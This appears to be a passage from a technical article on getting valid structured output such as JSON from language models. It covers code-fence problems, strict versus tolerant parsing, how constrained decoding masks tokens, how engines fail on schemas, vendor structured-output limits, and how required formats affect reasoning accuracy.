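The improvements support the idea that clashes between identical fences cause much of the trouble. But a tilde fence can't clash with backtick fences inside it, so the tilde row would be near 100% if the models had followed the prompt. Almost all of that row's failures came from the length check, which looks only for the outer fence's own character inside the block. Most of those replies must therefore have used the same character inside and outside, so the experiment measured whether the models followed the prompt as well as the effect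 of the fences.

A prompt instruction to use at least four backticks for the outer fence also helped only partly, reducing failures from 96% to 65%. It doesn't help if the content already contains a four-backtick fence.

For comparison, the researchers asked for JSON nested up to five or more levels deep. Every object from all nine models parsed, as did every object from seven newer models tested later. JSON's opening and closing brackets are different characters, so a closing bracket cannot be mistaken for an opening one. The comparison is a little unfair to Markdown, because the prompts tested only JSON's brackets. JSON strings start and end with the same character, but none of the prompts asked for strings full of quotation marks or backslashes.

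This perfect score is compatible with GPT-4o's 0% on GSM8K because Lee and Kang extracted the JSON from its code block before parsing it, whereas Galeone and colleagues gave the parser the entire reply.

Lee and Kang tested nine original models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and seven newer ones, the latest of which were available in July 2026. Most of the newer models rarely added an outer fence in the main test unless the prompt required one, which lowered their overall failure rates. When the prompt did require one, six of the seven still failed at least 96% of the time, including GPT-5.6 at 97.6%. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only 34.7% of the time, but it seems to have learned a habit of using four backticks more than the rule that the outer fence must be longer than the inner one. It chose a long enough outer fence in 86.1% of cases when the inner fence had three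 backticks, but in only 6.2% when the inner fence had four.

Some models can apply the rule if the prompt includes a reminder. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate fell to 21.3% with warnings, and to 0.7% with the most explicit one. GLM-4.7's rate stayed at 97.4%.

### Strict and tolerant parsers

A developer can handle stray formatting by making the parser more tolerant. Bray's standard permits this, but *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, a second JSON standard from TC39, the committee that maintains the JavaScript standard, recommends against it. Neither standard prevents a developer from cleaning up a reply before parsing it, which is how programs usually tolerate stray formatting in model output.

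The parser for the word game in *Less Is More* had three steps. It first removed code fences. If that wasn't enough, it searched the text for the first JSON object, to skip any preamble. The model also translated field names, writing "palabra" or "dicas" where the program expected "word" or "hints", so the third step ignored the names and identified each field by its type. About 15–20% of successful parses with Qwen3 needed this step. It worked because the object had one string and one list. An invoice with a total and a tax amount has two numbers, and the same method could swap them.

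Each repair relies on a guess about what the model meant, and some guesses are much safer than others:

| Repair | What it rescues | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a fence around the whole reply | A fenced object | Nothing, if the reply is one JSON value |
| Take the first object in the text | An object after a preamble | It returns a draft that the model went on to correct |
| Add missing closing brackets | A reply that hit its length limit | It returns a list without its last invoices, or a total of 12 from an unfinished 1249.50 |
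| Delete commas inside numbers | `{"total": 1,249.50}` | It merges two amounts in a list into one |
| Identify fields by type | Translated or misspelled names | It swaps two fields of the same type |

Suppose a model writes `{"total": 1294.50}`, then "Sorry, I swapped two digits", then `{"total": 1249.50}`. A strict parser rejects the reply, and the program can retry the request. A parser that takes the first object returns the wrong total without an error, even though the model corrected it later in the reply.

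The search pattern in the word game also can't match an object with more than one level of objects nested inside it. Given three levels in total, it skips the outermost bracket and returns an inner object as if it were the whole reply. This did no harm in the game, where the objects were flat, but a developer who copied the pattern into an invoice program might not notice the error for some time.

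Strict parsing also has a drawback, because every rejection means another call to the model, which is slow on a phone. If a quarter of replies have fences and each attempt is independent, a strict parser needs an average of 1/0.75, or 1.33, attempts per usable reply. The average can be much higher if attempts are not independent. Galeone and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, which makes the model choose the most probable token at each step. Repeating the same request then produces much the same reply, so Gemma 2 would have kept adding the fence until somebody changed the prompt. A retry should therefore include the rejected reply and the parser's error, or at least an instruction to leave out the fence.

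For most programs, a sensible compromise is to try a strict parse first, remove any surrounding code fence if that fails, and parse strictly again. If that also fails, the program should request a new reply from the model. Guessing at missing brackets or field names is reasonable in a word game, where a mistake produces an odd hint, but it's a bad idea in a program that pays invoices.

The program should also save the original reply and count how often it makes each repair. Otherwise the developer may not find out that a new model has started adding fences, or that a model has stopped producing usable output. The word game ended up with stock hints, such as the number of letters in the word, for when every attempt at parsing failed. *Less Is More* presents this as a strength, since the game is playable even if the model never succeeds. But a player could also finish the game without anyone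 noticing that the model wasn't working.

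## How constrained decoding forces output to fit a grammar

A program can safely strip a code fence from a finished reply, but most other repairs involve guessing. Constrained decoding prevents format errors while the model is still writing. Before the model writes each token, software called a grammar engine works out which tokens could still lead to a valid document and blocks the rest.

### Masking tokens

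The engine first compiles the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules that describes every text the schema allows. It then keeps a parser state, a record of where the text so far has got to in the grammar. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, write out the loop that follows:

1. Update the parser state with the latest token.
2. Compute the mask, a list that marks each token in the vocabulary as allowed or blocked.
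3. Run the model to get a probability for every token.
4. Set the probability of each blocked token to zero, and divide the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. This division is called renormalising.
5. Draw a token. If it is the end token, stop. Otherwise, add it to the text and return to step 1.

In symbols, let *x* be the text so far and *L* the set of complete texts that the grammar allows. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define the set of valid next tokens, written here as *A*(*x*):

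*A*(*x*) = { *v* : *xvy* is in *L* for some text *y* }

A token *v* is allowed if at least one continuation *y* would complete the document. The end token has its own rule, which *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) includes in its definition of the mask: it is allowed only if *x* is already in *L*. If the model gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v* | *x*), the new probability is

*p*′(*v* | *x*) = *p*(*v* | *x*) / *Z* if *v* is in *A*(*x*), and 0 otherwise,

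where *Z* is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens.

Take a schema with one true-or-false field, for whether a customer has paid an invoice:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {"paid": {"type": "boolean"}},
  "required": ["paid"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Apart from optional whitespace, only two texts satisfy it, `{"paid":true}` and `{"paid":false}`. Suppose the model is about to write its first token and considers four possibilities:

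| Token | Model's probability | Allowed | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Sure` | 0.60 | no | 0 |
| a code fence | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| `{"` | 0.08 | yes | 0.8 |
| `{` | 0.02 | yes | 0.2 |

The allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.1, so the engine divides 0.08 and 0.02 by 0.1. The token `{"` is still four times as likely as `{`, as it was before masking. But repeating this rescaling over a whole reply can distort the probabilities of complete answers and may reduce accuracy.

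Suppose the engine draws `{"`. The next characters have to be `paid":`, although the model can still divide them into tokens in different ways. The only real choice is the value. If the model gives `true` a probability of 0.7, `false` 0.2 and the string `"yes"` 0.1, masking removes `"yes"` and leaves `true` with about 0.78 and `false` with about 0.22. The engine then allows the closing bracket, followed by the end token.

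The mask blocks invalid tokens but gives the model no information about the format. OpenAI's JSON mode, for example, enforces valid JSON without a particular schema. OpenAI warns that if nothing in the prompt asks for JSON, the model may produce whitespace until it reaches the token limit. Whitespace is legal in many places in a JSON document, so a model that would otherwise write prose can keep producing it. The API therefore returns an error if the word "JSON" doesn't appear anywhere in the conversation. Anthropic deals with the problem by adding a system prompt that explains the expected format whenever a developer uses structured outputs, and the developer pays for the extra tokens.

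### Automata and stacks

For the schema with one boolean field, the engine needs only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from one to another as it reads characters. One state might mean "the opening bracket has appeared, and a quotation mark comes next". Finite automata can check text against any regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns in which `[0-9]+` means one or more digits. Outlines, an open-source engine, converted whole JSON schemas into regular expressions when Geng and colleagues tested it in late 2024.

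A fixed number of states isn't enough for nesting of unlimited depth. To check whether a closing bracket is legal, the engine has to track which brackets are still open, and there may be any number of them. A pushdown automaton tracks them with a stack, a pile of symbols that it can add to or remove from only at the top. It adds a symbol for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket.

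Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, illustrate this with sums such as `(1+2)+3`. After `1`, the engine allows a plus sign but blocks a closing parenthesis, because the stack is empty. After `(1`, it allows the closing parenthesis, because the stack holds an open one.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives a more practical example, a schema for web pages in which each component has a list of child components that follow the same schema. A section can contain a form, which contains a field, and so on. An engine based on finite automata could support this nesting to a fixed depth by using separate states for each level, but the automaton would grow quickly.

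Most engines use both types of machine. A lexer, which is a finite automaton, groups characters into units called terminals, such as a number, a string or a bracket. A parser with a stack then checks the order of the terminals. Guidance AI, which develops the llguidance engine, reports that the lexer alone can handle all but 0.1–1% of tokens. This saves a lot of time, because lexing takes much less computation than parsing.

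### Tokens that cross boundaries

Language models don't divide text where grammars do. Guidance AI gives this example:

```json
{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}
```

The Llama 3 tokenizer splits it into twelve tokens. The first, `{"`, contains an opening bracket and the start of a field name. The third, `":"`, ends the name, adds the colon and opens the value. The word "ULTIMATE" takes three tokens, none of which is a complete terminal.

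An engine therefore has to check a token one character at a time, sometimes through several terminals. A token such as `}]` is legal only if the innermost open bracket belongs to an object and the next one out belongs to a list. The engine has to accept `tru` as a legal start to `true` and then wait for the final letter. Numbers are awkward because they have no closing mark. After `12`, the number may be complete or another digit may follow, and the lexer can't determine which until it reads the next character.

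An engine could avoid the problem by allowing only tokens that match whole terminals. In the invoice example, it would block `{"` and force the model to begin with `{`, the less likely of the two. The output would still be valid JSON, but the model would have to write it in an unfamiliar sequence of tokens.

### Computing the mask quickly

The simplest way to compute a mask is to test every token with the parser. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 about 262,000, and Bhat and colleagues say that doing this from scratch takes seconds per step. Guidance AI says the engine has between 0.1 and 10 milliseconds, depending on the model and on how many requests the server is handling. The engine runs on the CPU while the GPU runs the model, so a mask that is ready in time causes almost no delay.

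The program can also draw a token first and check only that one. If the token is illegal, the program sets its probability to zero and draws again. This gives the same probabilities as masking, and it is fast when the first token drawn is legal. But in the worst case the program has to check the entire vocabulary, and the model can't start on the next token until the program has finished.

A common shortcut is to arrange the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same opening characters share a branch. Guidance AI shows how this works with a toy vocabulary of twelve tokens and a grammar that accepts only digits:

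- Five tokens start with `a`. The engine tries that letter once, the grammar rejects it, and the engine skips all five.
- The engine tries `1` and allows it, then follows the branch to allow `10`, `103` and `108`.
- It tries `e` after the 1 and rejects it, which rules out `1e`, `1e1` and `1e2` together.

The engine needs only six character checks to determine which of the twelve tokens are legal. It saves the most work when the grammar is strict, because it can skip most of the tree. Inside a JSON string, almost any token is legal, so the engine can skip very little. llguidance speeds up this case by using precomputed groups of ordinary text tokens.

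Other engines do more of the work in advance. Outlines computes a mask for every state of its automaton before the model starts writing, so each step needs little more than a lookup. In tests by Geng and colleagues, the median compilation time for Outlines was between 3.5 and 8 seconds on the five sets of schemas with full timings. Someone waiting for a single reply will notice that delay, though it becomes negligible when spread over a million uses of the same schema.

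A stack can have too many possible contents for an engine to prepare a mask for each. *XGrammar* (2024) separates tokens that can be checked in advance from those that depend on the context. At the end of an object, for example, `}` is always legal, but whether `}]` is legal depends on what is further down the stack. The engine stores the results for the first group and runs the parser only for the second. The paper reports speedups of up to 100 times over earlier engines.

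This still requires the engine to have the grammar beforehand, which is a problem for agents that receive different tools with each request. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) computes the stored decisions only when the model first reaches a given part of the grammar, and reuses them when another schema contains the same part. The paper reports compilation for tool calls more than six times as fast as in earlier engines.

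Parser Stack Classification, from a different team, avoids checking context-dependent tokens one by one during generation. For each token in the vocabulary, it builds a finite automaton that reads the parser's stack and determines whether the token is legal. The automaton for `}]`, for example, checks for an open object with an open list below it. The method then merges these automata into one that assigns each possible stack to a class with a precomputed mask. During generation, the engine checks the stack once per generated token, however large the vocabulary is. The researchers report that this produces masks up to 700 times faster than earlier methods do for programming languages, and up to 30 times faster for JSON. Preparation can take a long time for complex grammars, so they suggest that model developers do it once and share the results.

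llguidance needs little preparation and computes its masks as it goes. Its developers report an average of about 50 microseconds per mask and a starting time of about 2 milliseconds, on a benchmark of difficult JSON schemas. They also report that OpenAI had switched to llguidance for Structured Outputs by May 2025.

Constrained decoding can be faster than unconstrained decoding. After `{"` in the invoice example, the grammar allows only `paid":`, so the engine can add it without waiting for the model to generate each token. In the tests by Geng and colleagues on function signatures, Llama 3.1 8B took a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token without enforcement and 6.4 with Guidance, which skips ahead in this way. It took about 30 with either Outlines or llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs models and has its own grammar engine.

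### When the engine is wrong

Shortcuts like these are easy to get wrong. SynCode, an earlier engine, checked only the first two terminals in each token, which saved time but let some illegal tokens through. According to Bhat and colleagues, earlier research found that some optimised engines produced text outside the grammar, some blocked legal tokens, and some never finished preparing even simple grammars.

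Bhat and colleagues used Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, to write a correctness proof for an engine design named GreatGramma. The theorem is that the engine allows a token exactly when some continuation would complete the document, and allows the end token exactly when the document is complete. While writing the proof, they found a bug in the published design, which could accept the end token when the lexer was partway through a terminal. They corrected the design and proved the new version.

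The proof's main assumption is that some whitespace character can separate any two terminals without changing the meaning, and never appears inside any other terminal. In JSON, a line break meets this condition, but a space doesn't, because strings can contain spaces. Python and YAML may not meet it, because they give meaning to line breaks and indentation. The proof also takes the lexer and parser as given, so it doesn't cover mistakes in translating a JSON schema into a grammar. That translation is a major source of trouble in practice.

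### Schemas that engines can't enforce

JSONSchemaBench contains 9,558 real schemas from ten collections, including function signatures, settings files and schemas on GitHub. Geng and colleagues used eight of the collections to test six frameworks, as they call the engines and the vendors' features, and left out the easiest and hardest GitHub schemas. They generated one output per schema and checked it with a separate validator. These are the percentages of schemas for which the output was schema-valid:

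| Framework | Function signatures | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 90 | 38 | 13 |
| Guidance | 96 | 69 | 41 |
| llama.cpp | 95 | 57 | 39 |
| XGrammar | 93 | 52 | 28 |
| Outlines | 95 | 29 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 12 | 9 |
| Gemini | 86 | under 1 | under 1 |

Function signatures are usually short, and all six frameworks did reasonably well on them. OpenAI and Gemini scored low on larger schemas mostly because of schemas they refused to accept. OpenAI accepted only 9% of the largest GitHub schemas in the table, but every output for the ones it accepted was valid. The open-source engines accepted many more but failed on a good number of them. Outlines failed mainly because it ran out of time.

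Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, which released Guidance, the engine with the best results overall. The vendors' features ran with their own models, while the open-source engines used Llama 3.2 1B, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. The open-source versions tested date from November and December 2024, and OpenAI has since added support for text patterns and limits on the size of numbers.

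The reasons for failure have changed less. An engine can fail on a schema in three ways.

The decoding engine may not support the schema at all, often because its developers haven't implemented a keyword or because the compiled grammar would be too large. Some rules are also hard to express in a grammar. The keyword `uniqueItems`, for example, requires every item in a list to be different, so the engine would have to store the earlier items and compare each new one with them. A stack is badly suited to this because only its top is visible, and none of the six frameworks supported the keyword.

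The engine may be over-constrained, which means it blocks output that the schema allows. The model then can't give some valid answers, even if it assigns them a high probability. Mild over-constraint is normal. JSON Schema doesn't set an order for an object's fields, but OpenAI produces them in the order the schema lists them. Anthropic does too, except that it puts required fields before optional ones. This doesn't affect a program that looks up fields by name. But if a developer lists an optional `notes` field before a required total, so that the model can write notes before it gives the total, Anthropic will still put the notes after the total.

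The engine may also be under-constrained, meaning it allows output that breaks the schema. If a schema limits a temperature to 130 degrees and the engine ignores the limit, the model can write 1300. A developer who trusts the engine to enforce the schema won't have added a check. This is the most dangerous of the three failures because nothing reports an error.

To count these failures separately, Geng and colleagues used the official JSON Schema Test Suite, a collection of schemas with examples of valid and invalid JSON. They fed each example to the engine token by token to see whether the mask would have allowed it, so the result didn't depend on what any model would write. The table shows in how many of the 43 categories they tested each failure occurred at least once:

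| Failure | Outlines | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema would not compile | 42 | 37 | 3 | 25 |
| Over-constrained | 16 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Under-constrained | 8 | 7 | 38 | 1 |

XGrammar accepted nearly every schema but failed to enforce many of them. That may work well with a capable model, which will usually follow the schema anyway, but the developer has to validate the output afterwards. Guidance rejected more schemas and almost always enforced those it accepted.

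### Checking afterwards

A developer who has to validate the output anyway may find it simpler to rely on validation alone. *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, a study at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tested this on all 9,558 schemas. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick compared the vendors' structured output features with a loop that lets the model write freely, validates the result and sends any errors back, with up to five retries. They also tested retrying from scratch without telling the model what was wrong.

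| Model and method | Valid at first attempt | Valid in the end | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, structured output | 50.2% | 50.2% | 1.7 s |
| GPT-5 nano, plain retries | 86% | 94% | 4.1 s |
| GPT-5 nano, retries with errors | 86% | 94% | 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, structured output | 77.9% | 77.9% | 1.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain retries | 91% | 97% | 3.2 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, retries with errors | 91% | 98% | 3.1 s |

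The researchers report 95% coverage with one to three extra seconds per schema, compared with as little as 50% for popular implementations of constrained decoding. D'Antoni also worked on GreatGramma and its proof, so this criticism doesn't come from opponents of grammar engines.

Feedback explains less of the difference than it first appears to. GPT-5 nano produced valid output for 86% of the schemas on its first unconstrained attempt, before seeing any error messages. Retries added 8 points, and plain retries did about as well overall as retries with error messages. Feedback mattered mainly for GitHub schemas with more than 100 fields, where it added 4 to 6 points over plain retries. Most of the gap probably comes from schemas that the vendors' features rejected.

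How much this matters depends on who wrote the schema. A rejected schema is a real failure for a company that has to fill in other people's schemas, because it can't change them, but a developer designing a new schema sees the rejection on the first test and can rewrite it. The benchmark also counts every schema equally, however rare it is in practice. On function signatures, GPT-5 nano already scored 97.0% with structured output, against 98.8% for the loop with errors. Lee and colleagues add that JSON is a format models know well, and that constrained decoding may still be the better choice for unfamiliar languages or when there is no time for a second attempt.

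The study attributes part of the problem to JSON Schema rules that grammars can't express. Two of its examples, `minimum` and `multipleOf`, are unconvincing. For whole numbers, a finite automaton can check both digit by digit, and OpenAI now enforces both.

The two methods also work together. A developer can enforce a simplified schema that the engine supports, validate the output against the full schema, and send any errors back to the model. The model then can't break the basic structure, and it has to retry only when its output breaks one of the remaining rules.

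### The OpenAI and Anthropic features

When OpenAI introduced Structured Outputs in August 2024, it reported results from its own test of complex schemas. The older gpt-4-0613 scored under 40%. The newer gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI had trained to understand complicated schemas, scored 93% on its own and 100% with Structured Outputs, which adds constrained decoding. So the newer model and its training added more than 53 points, and constrained decoding added 7. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the schema training from the effects of other differences between the two models.

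Those last 7 points are still worth having, because at 93%, a program that sends 1,000 requests a day gets about 70 broken replies and needs code to detect and retry them.

Current models are much better, but both companies still offer enforcement, with different limits. These are the rules that OpenAI's guide gave in August 2026 and Anthropic's in October:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
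| Optional fields | none, but a field may be null | up to 24 per request |
| Fields with a choice of types | allowed, but not at the top level | up to 16 per request |
| Schemas that refer to themselves | supported | not supported |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | supported | not supported |
| Length of lists | minimum and maximum | only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| Size | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 enum values | 20 strict tools, and a limit on the compiled grammar |

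An enum is a fixed list of permitted values, and a strict tool is one whose arguments the engine forces to fit the schema. Both companies require `additionalProperties` to be false and return an error if the schema uses an unsupported feature. OpenAI also limits the combined length of all names and fixed values to 120,000 characters.

Anthropic estimates that each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space, because the field may be present or absent. OpenAI avoids this by making every field required, so a developer who wants an optional discount on an invoice gives it the type "number or null". OpenAI accepts a schema with 20 such fields, but Anthropic allows only 16 fields with a choice of types, so a developer moving the schema to Anthropic would have to make some of them optional instead.

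Anthropic compiles a grammar the first time it receives a schema, which delays that request. Compilation times out after 180 seconds. Anthropic keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, but must recompile it if the schema's structure changes, not just a description. Stored grammars don't have the same privacy protection as messages, so Anthropic tells developers who handle health records to keep patient information out of field names and enums.

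Anthropic also documents that its engine is under-constrained for enum values and doesn't guarantee their capitalisation. If the schema lists "Conversation topic 3", the model may return "Conversation Topic 3", and the API reports no error. A program that compares the strings exactly will find no match, so Anthropic advises ignoring case.

### Replies that end too soon

Neither company can guarantee a complete object if the reply reaches its token limit. The mask ensures that the text so far has some valid continuation, but not that the model will have room to write it. An invoice might end like this:

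```text
{"total": 1249.50, "currency": "USD", "due": "2027-0
```

The parser rejects the result even though every token was legal when the engine allowed it. The same thing can happen if text the developer chose as a stop signal appears inside a string.

A program should check why a reply ended before parsing it, because a reply cut off at the token limit may not fit the schema. Anthropic's API reports this cutoff with the stop reason `max_tokens`. One of OpenAI's two interfaces gives the finish reason `length`, and the other marks the response as incomplete. Anthropic advises sending the request again with a higher limit. Both APIs also report when the model has refused for safety reasons, since a refusal may not fit the schema either.

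An engine could in principle track the output limit and force the model to close all open strings and brackets before reaching it. But as with adding missing brackets afterwards, the object would parse even though data is missing, so an error is safer.

For some schemas, a developer can calculate a token limit that is always high enough. The longest answer to the one-field schema is `{"paid":false}`, which has 14 characters. Each token contains at least one character, so 14 tokens plus the end token are enough if the engine doesn't allow extra whitespace. If a schema contains a string or list of unlimited length, no limit is certain to be enough. The developer can set a high one, ask in the prompt for short values, or split a long list of invoices across several requests.

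## What a required format does to accuracy

Constrained decoding makes a reply parse, but the answer may be worse than the one the same model would have given in free text. The format tax is the model's accuracy in free text minus its accuracy on the same tasks when the developer requires a format.

A required format may affect accuracy in two ways. Asking for JSON in the prompt can change how the model works on the problem, for example by making it write fewer steps. Masking, which blocks tokens that would break the format, can also change the answer, even if the model's own probabilities stay the same. Developers need to know which cause matters more, because a better decoding method can help only with masking.

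### How masking changes the answer

Suppose a support system sorts customer messages, and its schema allows two labels, "billing address" and "refund". A customer writes that the bill is too high and asks for some money back. After the opening quotation mark, the model gives `bill` a probability of 0.9 and `refund` 0.1. After `bill`, it gives 0.99 to ` too high`, which would produce a label the schema doesn't allow, and only 0.01 to `ing address`. After `refund`, it always closes the quotation mark.

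Both first tokens can begin a valid label, so the mask allows both, and the engine draws `bill` 90% of the time. At the next step the mask blocks ` too high`, and renormalising raises the probability of `ing address` from 0.01 to 1. The system therefore files the complaint under "billing address" 90% of the time.

Without a mask, the model is more likely to write "refund" than "billing address". It writes "refund" with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and "billing address" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The valid labels have a total probability of 0.109, so "refund" has 0.1/0.109 of that, or about 92%, and "billing address" has about 8%.

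Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, derive the general rule. Let *Z*ₜ be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step *t*. If the model would write a complete valid text *z* with probability *p*(*z*), masking changes this to

*q*(*z*) = *p*(*z*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ).

An undistorted method would keep the odds between valid texts by dividing every *p*(*z*) by the same number, their total probability, which is 0.109 here. Masking divides "billing address" by 0.01 and "refund" by 1, so it gives the biggest boost to the label the model was least likely to finish.

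The distortion can occur even when no token is rare. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), the grammar allows 00000 and all 16 five-digit strings of zeros and ones that start with 1. A model that finds 0 and 1 equally likely should produce each of the 17 strings 1/17 of the time. With masking, half of its outputs are 00000, because it starts with 0 half the time and the grammar then allows only zeros.

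Since every *Z*ₜ is at most 1, masking never lowers the probability of a valid text. So if a model would write valid output 95% of the time without a mask, masking can't move the probability of any answer by more than 5 percentage points from its undistorted value. Describing the format in the prompt can reduce this maximum distortion by making valid output more likely, so it is worth doing even when an engine enforces the format.

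### Grammar-aligned decoding

Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, aims at the undistorted distribution. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) sets out the correction it needs. Let *c*(*x*) be the probability that the model, continuing freely from the text *x*, would end up with a valid document. The correct probability for the next token *v* is then

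*p*(*v* | *x*) × *c*(*xv*) / *c*(*x*).

In the support example, *c* is 0.01 after `bill` and 1 after `refund`, so the formula gives `bill` 8% and `refund` 92%. An ordinary mask checks only whether *c* is above zero.

*c* is a sum over every valid continuation, and the program has to run the model to find the probability of each one. This is easy with two labels, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible sequences of 20 tokens, so nobody can compute the sum exactly for an ordinary document.

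A program can avoid computing *c* by letting the model write freely and throwing away every invalid reply. The replies that remain have the right distribution. In the example, this takes an average of about nine attempts per label (1/0.109), and it could take millions for a long document in an unfamiliar format.

Park and colleagues' own method, ASAp, starts from ordinary masking and improves with each sample. When it finds an invalid continuation, it subtracts that continuation's probability from the tokens leading to it. Once it has found ` too high`, for instance, `bill` loses nearly all its advantage. With enough samples, the method approaches the right distribution. But as *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out, ASAp has to discover each error before it can subtract its probability, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the text.

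Even perfect grammar-aligned decoding would only restore the model's relative probabilities for valid texts. If a schema has a field for the answer but none for the reasoning, an answer drawn from those probabilities may be little better than a guess. The method makes most sense when a program needs a fair spread of samples, such as varied inputs for testing other software.

### The dispute over *Let Me Speak Freely?*

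The public argument about formats and accuracy started when Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that required formats made models worse at reasoning. They tested five models with nine variants of each prompt. These are average GSM8K scores for four of them, with the format requested only in the prompt:

| Model | Free text | JSON, no schema | JSON with a schema |
|---|---|---|---|
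| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Claude's sharp drop in accuracy probably has more to do with parsing than with reasoning, because about 60% of its JSON replies to GSM8K had parsing errors. GPT-3.5 is a better example of a loss in reasoning, because its accuracy fell 27 points even though only 0.13% of its replies had parsing errors.

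Tam and colleagues also tested JSON mode and found one clear reason it can lower accuracy. When the task was to join the last letters of several words, every GPT-3.5 reply in JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model gave its answer before working it out. On classification tasks, where the model only picks a label, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better.

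In November 2024, Kurt disputed the three sets of evaluations behind the claim that JSON mode does worse than free text. The rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*, appeared on the blog of .txt, a company that sells structured generation software.

In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) later reviewed the prompts and logs and found several errors. In a task about tracking objects as people swap them, two prompts listed seven choices, A to G, but told the model to pick one of "four". Some worked examples were unrelated to the task.

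Parsing caused problems too. Tam and colleagues used a language model to extract the final answers, hoping it would act as a perfect parser, but it sometimes corrected the answers. If a model put hyphens or spaces between the letters in the last-letter task, the extracting model could remove them and turn a wrong answer into a right one.

How researchers extract answers from free-text replies can decide whether a required format appears to raise or lower accuracy. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on the swapping task, Qwen3 1.7B's free-text replies scored 3.5% when a program looked for the words "answer is" and 44.4% when a larger model read the same replies. With constrained JSON, the small model scored 27.7%, which is higher than the first score but lower than the second.

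These errors make the 2024 figures unreliable, but they don't refute the main finding. Nguyen and colleagues still found that models usually did worse on reasoning tasks when constrained from the first token than when allowed to reason freely first.

### Separating the prompt from the mask

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested the two causes separately by comparing free text with output from a prompt that requested a format, then adding a mask to the same prompt.

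The study covered JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Six of the ten models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and four were closed and available through an API. The tasks were competition maths (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and open-ended writing (WritingBench). For the main comparison, the researchers turned off the hidden reasoning that some models can do before replying.

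A right answer counted even if the reply didn't parse. The researchers first extracted the maths answers with ordinary software and measured an average loss of 10.1 points on MATH-500. The software was missing correct answers inside markup. When a language model judged the replies instead, the loss fell to 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent loss had been a scoring error.

The table shows average accuracy on the three reasoning tasks and the change in percentage points across the formats:

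| Model | Free text | Prompt only | Prompt and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
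| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Across 72 combinations of six open-weight models, three reasoning tasks and four formats, the format had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in 39. In 36 of those, the effect appeared with the prompt alone, and masking added to it in 12 of the 36. The other 3 showed a loss only under masking.

Those counts understate the effect of masking, because a small extra loss is hard to detect with 198 to 500 questions per task. Average accuracy for the open-weight models was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% with the prompt alone and 55.7% with masking added. Masking therefore caused 1.6 of the 5.8 points lost, or more than a quarter. But it also raised the share of valid replies from about 56% to 92%, which is worth the lost accuracy for a program that can't use an invalid reply.

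Adding a description of the format or worked examples to the prompt didn't remove the loss of accuracy. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of formatted replies were shorter than the free-text reply to the same question, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers were most likely to become wrong when the reply became much shorter or much longer. The pattern was nearly the same with and without a mask, which suggests that the request for a format leads models to cut or redirect their reasoning.

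About a quarter of the answers that were right in free text became wrong when the models had to follow a format. That figure overstates the harm because the models answered each question only once, at a temperature of 1, and some answers would also have changed on a second free-text attempt.

In some cases, a required format improved accuracy. Olmo 3.1 32B did better on logic puzzles with a format than without one, largely because 16% of its free-text replies were guesses with no reasoning. The format had a field for reasoning, and the model filled it in.

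Asking for LaTeX also lowered the score for writing quality by about 5 to 16 points in the five models tested. Another language model assigned the scores. Removing the markup before judging made little difference, which suggests that the drop was not mainly a penalty for the markup itself.

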